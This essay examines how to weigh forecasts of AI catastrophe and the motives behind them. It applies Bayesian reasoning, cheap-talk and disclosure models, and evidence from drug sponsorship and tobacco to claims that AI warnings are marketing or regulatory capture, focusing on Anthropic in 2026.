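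People can easily pick examples like these to suit an argument. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who advertised his successes heavily. And when many people make predictions, some will be right by luck. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* describes a swindler who tells half of 1,000 people that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who heard the right prediction. After eight rounds, about four people believe he is infallible. Scores that cover every participant and every question avoid this problem, so the tournament and the 2025 survey deserve more weight than a list of famous successes or failures.

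### Capabilities are one step of the argument

A forecaster can be right that AI will become very capable and wrong about whether it will kill people. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but their final estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI was 0.12%. If the events of 2026 persuaded them to raise the 90% to 100%, and nothing else in their reasoning changed, the 0.12% would become about 0.13%. The concerned participants' estimate was 20%, so a mathematical proof produced by AI would barely narrow the gap between the two groups.

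Speed matters more to the LEAP panel, whose median expert put the chance of a catastrophe (10% of humanity) by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A listener who accepts both figures, and whom the recent results persuade to move 30 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid, should add

0.30 × (10% − 2%) = 2.4 percentage points

to the estimate. That is a real change, but it relies entirely on the panel's judgement of what rapid progress would do, which nobody has been able to score.

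The 2025 survey also asked a question that came a little closer to measuring danger, which was whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. So even a worried group underestimated one dangerous ability. But the rating is OpenAI's own judgment of what a model could help someone do, and it doesn't count actual attacks.

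### Whether accuracy carries over

A good forecasting record may reflect a general skill at prediction that would also apply to extinction. The best evidence for such a skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which the same small group of amateurs kept outperforming everyone else on international affairs. Slate Star Codex discusses whether they would do as well on other subjects. The 2022 tournament provides partial evidence. Superforecasters, whose reputation came mostly from geopolitics, matched specialists who were answering questions in their own fields, but did worse on AI.

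The same essay reports a rough analysis of a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong. People whose stated confidence better matched how often they were right were slightly more likely to believe in global warming. The correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The correlation with expecting a global catastrophe soon was even smaller.

Forecasters who are good at one kind of question may be worse at another, even on the same subject. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But they did significantly worse about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe given rapid AI progress are also conditional. The finding may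 not hold for people, but it is a reason to check whether a good record on one kind of question carries over to another before relying on it.

Experts can also become less accurate by relying too heavily on good track records. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. They tossed the coin, saw everyone's past accuracy, and combined their own evidence with the opinions of the best predictors. Under plausible conditions, they ended up less accurate than scientists who ignored each other's opinions, and the most trusted were less reliably the most accurate. This happened because the group settled too early on the views of a few. The same could happen if AI researchers now adopted the p(doom) of those who foresaw the Riemann proof.

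### Why survival so far proves little

Humanity's survival through years of warnings about AI is not evidence against the warnings about AI far beyond human ability, because nobody has built such a system. Suppose a listener is torn between the view that such a system would kill everyone with a probability of 50% and the view that the probability is 1%. Under both views, humanity had the same chance of reaching December 2026. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and survival should not move the listener toward either view.

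Survival does count against the view that systems like today's could already kill everyone, but only slightly. Someone who put that risk at 2% a year when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 gave humanity a chance of

0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

of getting through the next four years. Someone who saw no risk gave 100%. A listener who began evenly divided between them should now give the first view 48%.

If a speaker said from the start that the danger comes from superhuman systems, the absence of a disaster before such systems exist does not count against the warning. A sceptic may compare the speaker to a cult leader who explains away each quiet year by setting a new date for the end of the world, but this speaker stated the condition in advance. The listener should count the forecast as a failure if the speaker gave a year and the systems arrived without the disaster.

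Events short of extinction can provide earlier evidence. Harford points out that we can observe smaller losses of money or life, and that these might tell us something about larger risks. He describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. We will also be able to check the LEAP panel's forecast of smaller disasters long before 2100.

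## What a motive does to the value of a claim

Suppose a factory owner publishes a study showing that the plant's pollution is within the legal limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a similar case to show that a self-serving claim can still be sound. How much the owner's interest matters depends on what readers can check. If anyone can repeat the measurements with a meter at the fence, it doesn't matter who paid for the study. But if only the company's staff can reach the chimney, readers have to take the measurements on trust, and the owner's interest is a reason to trust them less.

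A speaker's motive matters when the listener has to rely on testimony, but not when the listener can check each step of the argument. Most real arguments combine testimony with steps the listener can check. A speaker may reason correctly from a measurement that nobody else has seen, or give five sound arguments for one side and leave out six for the other. A listener who has checked every step of the reasoning can therefore still ask about motives, but only because they may have taken evidence on trust or not heard all the relevant arguments.

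### The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem

Philosophers say someone commits the genetic fallacy if they call a belief false merely because of where it came from. German scientists were among the first to discover that smoking causes cancer, and Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how the tobacco industry brought up this history when Western countries considered bans of their own. But the Nazi regime's crimes have no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

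The origin of a belief can still be evidence. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement defends reasoning from the fact that people believe something to the best explanation of why they believe it. If three hikers come down a mountain by different paths and all report a bear, the best explanation is that there is a bear. Klement adds that the same kind of reasoning can refute such arguments. If the hikers turn out to work for a company that sells bear spray, their reports have a second possible explanation, and it is less certain that there is a bear.

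An ad hominem argument attacks a claim by attacking the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the circumstantial version as an allegation that the claim rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. The philosopher Douglas Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses "circumstantial" for a different charge, that a speaker's actions contradict their words. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." It would be a fallacy for the child to conclude that the argument against smoking is worthless, because the parent may have excellent evidence that smoking harms the lungs. The child can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity, though the parent can reply that nicotine is addictive.

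Two of the questions Walton recommends asking about such attacks apply equally well to self-interest. One is whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility. The other is whether the critic concludes that the speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false. Walton thinks an attack can be reasonable if it only lowers trust.

Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that the fallacy does not exist, because people hardly ever offer a personal attack as proof that a claim is false. He discusses a letter to a Canadian newspaper about the actress Brigitte Bardot, who had called for an end to the seal hunt. The letter listed her convictions for inciting hatred and asked whether she was fit to teach Canadians about compassion. According to Hitchcock, press reports attributed no arguments to Bardot, and her call drew attention mainly because she was famous,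 so it was fair to question her standing. The letter's writer was an executive of the Fur Council of Canada, so readers could reasonably question his standing too.

Hitchcock may be right about what people write, but readers can still infer more from an attack than its author claimed. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. One way to guard against this is to work out how much a motive should lower confidence in a claim.

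### How large the discount should be

Imagine a town below an old dam. A resident thinks there is a 5% chance that the dam is in serious danger of failing, and then an engineer warns that it is. Suppose the engineer would give this warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the resident's belief should rise to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

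Of a thousand such dams, 50 would be dangerous and 950 sound. The engineer would warn about 40 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 230 warnings, or 17%, would be correct.

Now the resident learns that the engineer's firm would get the repair contract. Suppose this motive raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.2 to 0.6. The engineer then warns about 570 of the sound dams, so only 40 of the 610 warnings are correct, or about 7%. An engineer who would warn about every dam gives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct, so the resident's estimate should stay at 5%.

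| Engineer | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no motive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 17% |
| Has a motive, with an even chance that it affects the warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 10% |
| Has a motive that does affect the warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7% |
| Would warn regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

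A motive can thus cancel the value of a warning, but it does not turn the warning into evidence of safety. When the resident hears the warning first and learns about the motive later, the resident's belief falls from 17% to 7%. This fall only removes most of what the warning had added, though it is easy to mistake for good news about the dam. For the belief to drop below the original 5%, the engineer would have to be *more* likely to warn about a sound dam than about a dangerous one, and the hope of a contract is a reason to warn about both.

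The same holds for reassurance. Suppose someone with no stake would call the dam safe with probability 0.8 if it were sound and 0.2 if it were dangerous. Hearing that person call it safe should lower the resident's probability that the dam is dangerous from 5% to 1.3%. If the owner's interest raises the chance of calling a dangerous dam safe from 0.2 to 0.6, the owner's reassurance should lower that probability only to 3.8%. If the owner would call any dam safe, the probability should stay at 5%. Residents who distrust the owner have no reason to treat the reassurance as a sign of danger.

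Nobody can measure these probabilities for a particular speaker, and 0.6 is a made-up number. But if the motive makes false alarms more common, though never more common than true ones, the resident can still be confident that the belief ends up between 5% and 17%.

### When belief should fall below its starting point

When a speaker with a stake in a claim doesn't produce evidence that would probably exist if the claim were true, listeners should believe the claim less. Suppose the engineer has inspected the dam and would warn the town whether or not the wall was cracked. If it were cracked, there would be a 90% chance of convincing photographs, and if it were sound there would be none. Of the thousand dams, 5 dangerous ones and all 950 sound ones would yield no photographs. If the engineer shows none, the resident's belief that the dam is dangerous should therefore fall to 5 in 955, or about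 0.5%.

The missing photographs lower belief in the engineer's claim, and the motive makes their absence stronger evidence. An engineer with nothing to gain might not bother to show photographs, but one who hopes for a contract has a strong reason to, so the most likely explanation is that there are none. Their absence means much less if the engineer never had access to the wall or the owner has forbidden publication.

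The resident's original 5% may also have come from earlier warnings by the engineer's firm. If so, news of the contract is a reason to lower that figure too.

### How an interest distorts what people say

People who accuse a speaker of having a motive often mean that the speaker does not believe what they are saying. Private messages or actions can reveal such a lie. If an engineer warns the town about the dam and then buys a house just below it, the purchase gives people reason to doubt that the engineer believes the warning, although there may be an innocent explanation, as with the parent who smokes.

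Goldman points out that interests can also distort a sincere opinion. An expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a financial reason to give strong testimony in the next trial, and may come to believe it. The witness would then say the same thing in private, so private messages would not reveal the distortion. Evidence of self-deception has to come from comparisons. Researchers can give the same file to experts working for opposite sides and see whether their conclusions differ, or check whether an expert's past mistakes mostly favoured the side that paid.

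A speaker who reports selectively can still say only true things. For example, a company might run ten studies and publish only the four it likes. Readers can't detect this from the four studies, however carefully they read them. But if researchers have to list each study in a public register before they begin it, anyone can see that six are missing.

A financial interest may have had no effect on a person's opinion. The staff of a dam-safety charity, like AI safety researchers, may have been worried before they applied, in which case the pay did not cause their worry. The best evidence of this selection effect is what they said before they took the job. Even if they were already worried, the salary may make it harder for them to change their minds later.

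Speakers often respond to all four charges by showing that they mean what they say. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it doesn't address the other three.

### What economists' models add

Economists have studied how a listener should treat a speaker whose interests are known. In models of cheap talk, the speaker's statement has no direct effect on either side's payoff, and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two want somewhat different things, the speaker can credibly reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies. The listener can learn more when their interests are more similar.

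Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and it also fits the dam. Suppose damage runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The town wants to prepare for the true level, but the engineer wants it to prepare for a level 10 points higher. If the town believed the engineer's exact numbers, the engineer would add 10 to each. The town would learn to subtract 10, the engineer would add more, and soon the town could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

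A less precise report can still be credible. Suppose the engineer says "minor" when the damage is below 30 and "serious" when it is above. The town then prepares for the middle of the range, which is 15 after "minor" and 65 after "serious". If the true level is exactly 30, the engineer wants the town to prepare for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the engineer has no preference between the two words. Below 30 the engineer prefers "minor", and above 30 "serious", so there is no reason to lie. If the engineer's bias is only 5 points, a report with three grades can be credible. At 25 points or more, no graded report is credible, and the town should ignore the engineer.

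So the listener should be most suspicious of the precision in an estimate from a speaker with a stake in the matter, but can still take the rough message seriously. A speaker who tends to exaggerate also tells the listener more by saying "minor" than by saying "serious", because "minor" covers only 30 points of the scale and "serious" covers 70.

In the model, a speaker who always wants the listener to answer yes to a yes-or-no question conveys no information by talking. The same is true if the two have exactly opposite interests. An opponent's claim isn't even evidence that the reverse is true, because an opponent who noticed the listener believing the reverse of every claim would start telling the truth.

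People with a strong interest can still be informative about things in which they have no stake. Wolitzky describes a seller who earns the same from either of two products and would say anything to make a sale. The buyer can ignore the praise but still believe the seller about which product is better. In the example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and both sides are better off.

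Other models assume that the speaker can hide facts but cannot invent them. Milgrom analysed such a salesman in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and found that he ends up revealing everything that matters. Suppose ten used cars have certified quality scores from 1 to 10, and all the sellers hide them at first. Buyers assume each car scores the average, 5.5, so the sellers of cars scoring 6 or more show their certificates. Buyers then know that the hidden scores average 3, so the sellers of the 4 and the 5 show theirs too. This continues until only the worst car's score is hidden, and buyers can infer it.

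This is why the missing photographs of the dam were such strong evidence. But the argument depends on the listener knowing when the speaker is holding something back. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, tests sometimes give no clear result, so a silent seller may have found something bad or nothing at all. Buyers cannot assume the worst, so some bad news stays hidden. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the seller will choose the most favourable ones. A guest in a short television interview is in much the same position as that seller.

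Real listeners are less suspicious than the model requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could show another a piece of information or withhold it. Players mostly showed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Making speakers declare their interests does not always help. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, models a seller who gives buyers information partly to steer them towards more profitable goods. Once buyers know which goods those are, steering no longer works, and the seller may stop giving information, which can leave the buyers worse off.

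*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two kinds of model as the ends of a scale, which runs from cases where lying carries no penalty to cases where it is impossible. Most public statements fall in between, because a speaker can lie but risks exposure.

### Who paid for the drug study

Medicine has the best measurements of how an interest affects what people claim. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, though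 the reviewers rated the evidence for the second as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship affected them.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly all the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists some of the ways they think sponsors could influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they present the conclusions. A company might, for example, run an otherwise flawless trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival.

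Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results. A reader who can follow the numbers is therefore safer relying on the results than on the conclusions, where authors have more freedom to present the findings favourably.

The effect may be larger for food. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. Among the studies that tested the effect of a drink directly, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

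A patient cannot tell from these figures how far to discount a sponsored study. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent studies are favourable 90% of the time when a drug works and 30% when it does not. Then 60% of independent studies are favourable, and a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3. If sponsored studies are favourable about a third more often, about 80% of them are favourable. Sponsors could reach 80% by slanting their studies so that 95% are favourable when the drug works and 65% when it does not, which would lower the likelihood ratio to about 1.5. They could also reach it with honest studies if five-sixths of the drugs they tested worked. The likelihood ratio would then still be 3, and patients would have no reason to discount the studies.

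The mismatch between results and conclusions suggests that slanting causes at least some of the difference. Researchers would have to know which drugs work to find out how much.

### The tobacco industry's doubt

We do know the truth about tobacco. By the end of 1953 several studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, denying that there was proof and promising to pay for research. For decades afterwards they financed and publicised work that made the question look open. Smokers who thought scientists were still arguing had less reason to quit, so the companies did not have to show that smoking was safe. A 1969 memo from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, contains the line "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the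 companies had deceived the public for decades.

In a 1998 study of 106 review articles on passive smoking, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured how strongly ties to the tobacco industry were associated with experts' opinions. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Of the other 75, 10 did. Differences in the quality of the articles did not explain the gap.

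Passive smoking does cause disease, so these figures show how often each group would offer reassurance about a real danger, which is the number that was missing for drugs. Authors with industry links did so 94% of the time. Even if they would always have called passive smoking harmless had it been harmless, the likelihood ratio of their verdict would be only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06, so a reader could ignore it. For the other authors, the same calculation gives a ratio of up to 7.5. The companies may have changed the authors' minds or chosen authors who already agreed with them, but the reader would discount the verdict by the same amount in either case.

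But studies of smokers, not the industry's motive, showed that smoking was dangerous. Internal papers, many released through lawsuits, later revealed that some of the companies' scientists had privately accepted the link to cancer. Those admissions were evidence of danger because the scientists knew the research and had no reason to exaggerate the harm. They also proved that the public denials were lies, but they came out long after smokers had needed to know.

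### What carries over to forecasts

A p(doom) is close to pure cheap talk, because nobody can check whether the speaker believes it, and a speaker can say 30% as easily as 10%. If the speaker has a stake in the answer, the cheap-talk model suggests listening for the rough message, such as whether they think the danger is negligible or serious, and giving little weight to the exact number.

An AI company can publish or withhold the results of tests on its own models, much as a used-car seller can show or withhold a car's certificate. If the company describes alarming or reassuring results but withholds the details, a listener has some reason to suspect that the details are less impressive. That suspicion should be weaker when publication could help someone misuse the model, because then even a company with strong evidence might withhold it.

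The drug studies also make the UCL team's complaint about the choice of questions in the AI Impacts survey more credible. Checking a survey's method for errors would not reveal the effect of that choice, just as it did not for the sponsored trials.

The size of these effects can't be applied to forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Cochrane could compare sponsored studies with thousands of trials that had other funding, and Barnes and Bero could compare opinions with a known truth. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against a known truth, and there are few comparisons of people with different interests. One is the AI Impacts survey, where the medians for industry and university researchers matched, but we can learn little from it about the companies with the most at stake.

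It is also harder to tell which conclusion benefits someone who warns about AI. A drug company gains when a study favours its drug, so readers know which conclusions to discount. Someone who warns about AI may gain attention or funding by doing so, but may also lose money or friends. If the losses are larger, the speaker is less likely than someone with no stake to raise a false alarm, and the warning deserves more weight.

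## Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

In the autumn of 2026 Alex Kantrowitz complained in his newsletter, Big Technology, that only two opinions about AI risk still reached the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing for AI companies. Other critics accuse the companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or accuse people who warn from outside the companies of wanting grants, jobs and attention. People who play down the danger also have interests.

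Each accusation is a guess about people's motives. If it is right, there should be evidence a non-expert can check, such as what a company tells its investors or who would pay for the rules it proposes.

### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term criti-hype for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. For example, someone who warns that an app can control people's minds repeats the company's boast to advertisers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to fears of an AI that fires the world's nuclear weapons.

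Several writers revived the idea that warnings of AI doom are a sales pitch in the autumn of 2026. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle office e-mail. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors.

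Seymour and Serazio don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, and Hubinger backed him up and stayed. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, whether or not anyone intends them to be. But an unintended benefit is a reason to doubt a warning only if it affects what people say.

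Ordinary customers don't seem to be the audience for the warnings. If companies used fear to sell AI, it ought to appear in their advertisements, but Serazio, a professor of communication, studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) imagines a salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly but has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith would send him away and call the FBI.

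Investors could be one audience for an AI company's warnings. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Firms list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who later lose money, so the section's length may not mean that Anthropic is selling fear. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. The next longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers.

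In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi read Anthropic's S-1 filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Six weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had told the public that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. So Anthropic sounded calmer when it was asking for money than its chief executive did when he was asking for a slowdown. If fear attracted investors, we would expect the reverse, although investors had all seen the headlines by then and may not have needed a reminder.

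Kantrowitz thinks the marketing theory also gets the companies' interests backwards. The companies have to grow fast to justify their valuations, and warnings encourage politicians to call for hearings and for pauses on new data centres. If the warnings are marketing, he writes, they are "a massive failure". Some later events support him. Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October Washington was coming to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability".

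Kantrowitz also thought the warnings could reduce enthusiasm for the companies' planned share sales. But Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering on record. A believer in criti-hype could argue that fear had made the company look powerful, while Kantrowitz could argue that investors bought the shares despite the warnings because the business was growing. By Zvi's account, quarterly revenue had just grown by 45% in three months, which was disappointing by Anthropic's standards. Nobody knows how the sale would have gone without the warnings, so its success is hardly evidence for either explanation.

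The same goes for the share price. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote.

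Tech Trenches objects mainly to the timing of Anthropic's warnings, arguing that every one in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's first essay appeared ten days before the company released a new model, and the second appeared eleven days after its shares began trading. But almost any date that autumn would have looked suspicious, because Anthropic released models on September 22 and November 9, published its prospectus on October 26 and listed its shares on November 19. Of the 80 days from September 12 to November 30, 69 fell within eleven days of one of those events, so two essays published on random days would both have fitted the pattern about 74% of the time.

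The idea of extinction by AI is also older than commercial chatbots like Claude. Prospect traces the current warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Marketing cannot explain why people first had the fear, though it may help explain why companies tolerate employees who voice it.

Seymour's charge that the fear serves as a justification is harder to answer. If a careful company believes that careless ones will build dangerous AI anyway, the danger becomes its reason to build AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes founding Anthropic on the similar reasoning that a careful company at the front can pull the rest of the industry up to its standards. The company therefore has a use for the message that AI is extremely dangerous in the wrong hands but manageable in the right ones. According to Smith, Amodei has several times put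 the chance that things go very badly at 25%. Amodei now writes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". A listener worried about the commercial motive should discount the second statement more than the first, because the company profits from being the one trusted to make those choices.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture is the use of regulation by the companies it is supposed to restrain. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites US airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major carrier into the market.

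The investor David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 he accused the company of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told him and Sam Altman of OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission. He added that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework first, everyone would know what they were after.

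His objection to the November proposals was more specific. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the costs are fixed ones "that big labs can absorb". The logic is sound. If testing and outside evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

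But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would cover only the companies that build the most advanced models and would exempt smaller ones. That leaves out most start-ups and the small custom models that Sacks said he was worried about. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, gave a similar answer in 2025, defending simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups. The charge still has force for a company that is trying to catch up, because it would have to pay for the tests as soon as it came near the frontier, probably with far less money than Anthropic. According to Townhall, the most exposed competitor is Meta, whose freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

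The proposals would also burden Anthropic by delaying the work it depends on most. Amodei wants every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress probably came from the company's own use of AI.

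How much the wait would hurt Anthropic depends on whether its competitors must wait too. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and waited 90 days alone, it would lose that lead. If the law made everyone wait, Anthropic would earn its revenue later but keep its place. Amodei acknowledged this in September, when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The law he wants would therefore hurt Anthropic much less than the solo slowdown Sacks dared him to try. That is consistent with capture, but also with an honest belief that one company slowing down alone would achieve little.

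Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Regulators could block Anthropic's models. The company would remain liable for harm its products cause, which answers Townhall's complaint that the September essay had left liability out. American states could pass stricter laws, whereas a company trying to control its regulator would presumably prefer to deal with only one.

The best evidence against Amodei's sincerity is a draft bill that, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress before Politico reported on it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only by going to court, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though an Anthropic employee said two days later that the company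 would revise that part. The draft is a reason to doubt that Anthropic wants rules as strict as those its chief executive now asks for. But lobbying for weaker rules serves a company's interest in being left alone, which Sacks's allies share, rather than an interest in burdening its rivals.

Some critics also suspect the proposed evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR takes no money from AI companies. Amodei's case for a slowdown relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so that finding doesn't settle whether METR is independent, and one that embarrassed the company would be more informative.

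Capture also cannot explain why some people think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. No incumbent would back such a ban, because it would forbid the product the company hopes to sell.

### Grants, careers and attention

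Kantrowitz rejects the marketing theory for the companies but thinks it partly fits individual whistleblowers. He writes that they can expect invitations to big podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Nate Soares, for example, has a book to sell. Kantrowitz adds that these rewards don't invalidate their warnings.

The largest sum that critics mention is Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic spending on AI safety advocacy, which Townhall's column puts at more than $1 billion without giving a source or a period. The column also notes that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic. The column concludes that the company's owners finance the movement that wants to regulate it, and treats this as part of the capture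 strategy. But an investor in Anthropic who pays people to demand limits on AI also risks lowering the value of his own shares.

Money on this scale could affect a small field. A safety organisation that concluded the danger was negligible would struggle to justify another grant. Goldman's worry about a bias shared by a whole discipline applies here, because the other experts a novice might ask for a second opinion often have the same funders.

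Grants don't seem to be the main source of the concern, however, because people who receive none are concerned too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the usual median of 5%. Grants might help explain why safety specialists give 25% or more, although people who were already worried are also more likely to choose that work.

People who offer reassurance can get attention too. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay against the warnings with one by Soares, and asked readers to subscribe for full access to both.

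### What reassurance is worth

CBS News expected Anthropic's value to exceed $1 trillion and noted that the value of AI companies depends on the continued spread of a technology that even its developers say could do worldwide harm. Shareholders in these companies lose money if public fear stops that spread. By Zvi's estimate, Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and it can pay for that only if its business keeps growing.

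The industry spends money on politics to avoid restrictions. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* cites a Wall Street Journal report that by October 2025 technology companies had put more than $100 million into super PACs that favour AI-friendly policies. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The 2026 midterm elections were still a year away, so the final total was probably higher. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's amount, and Meta and Google spent more.

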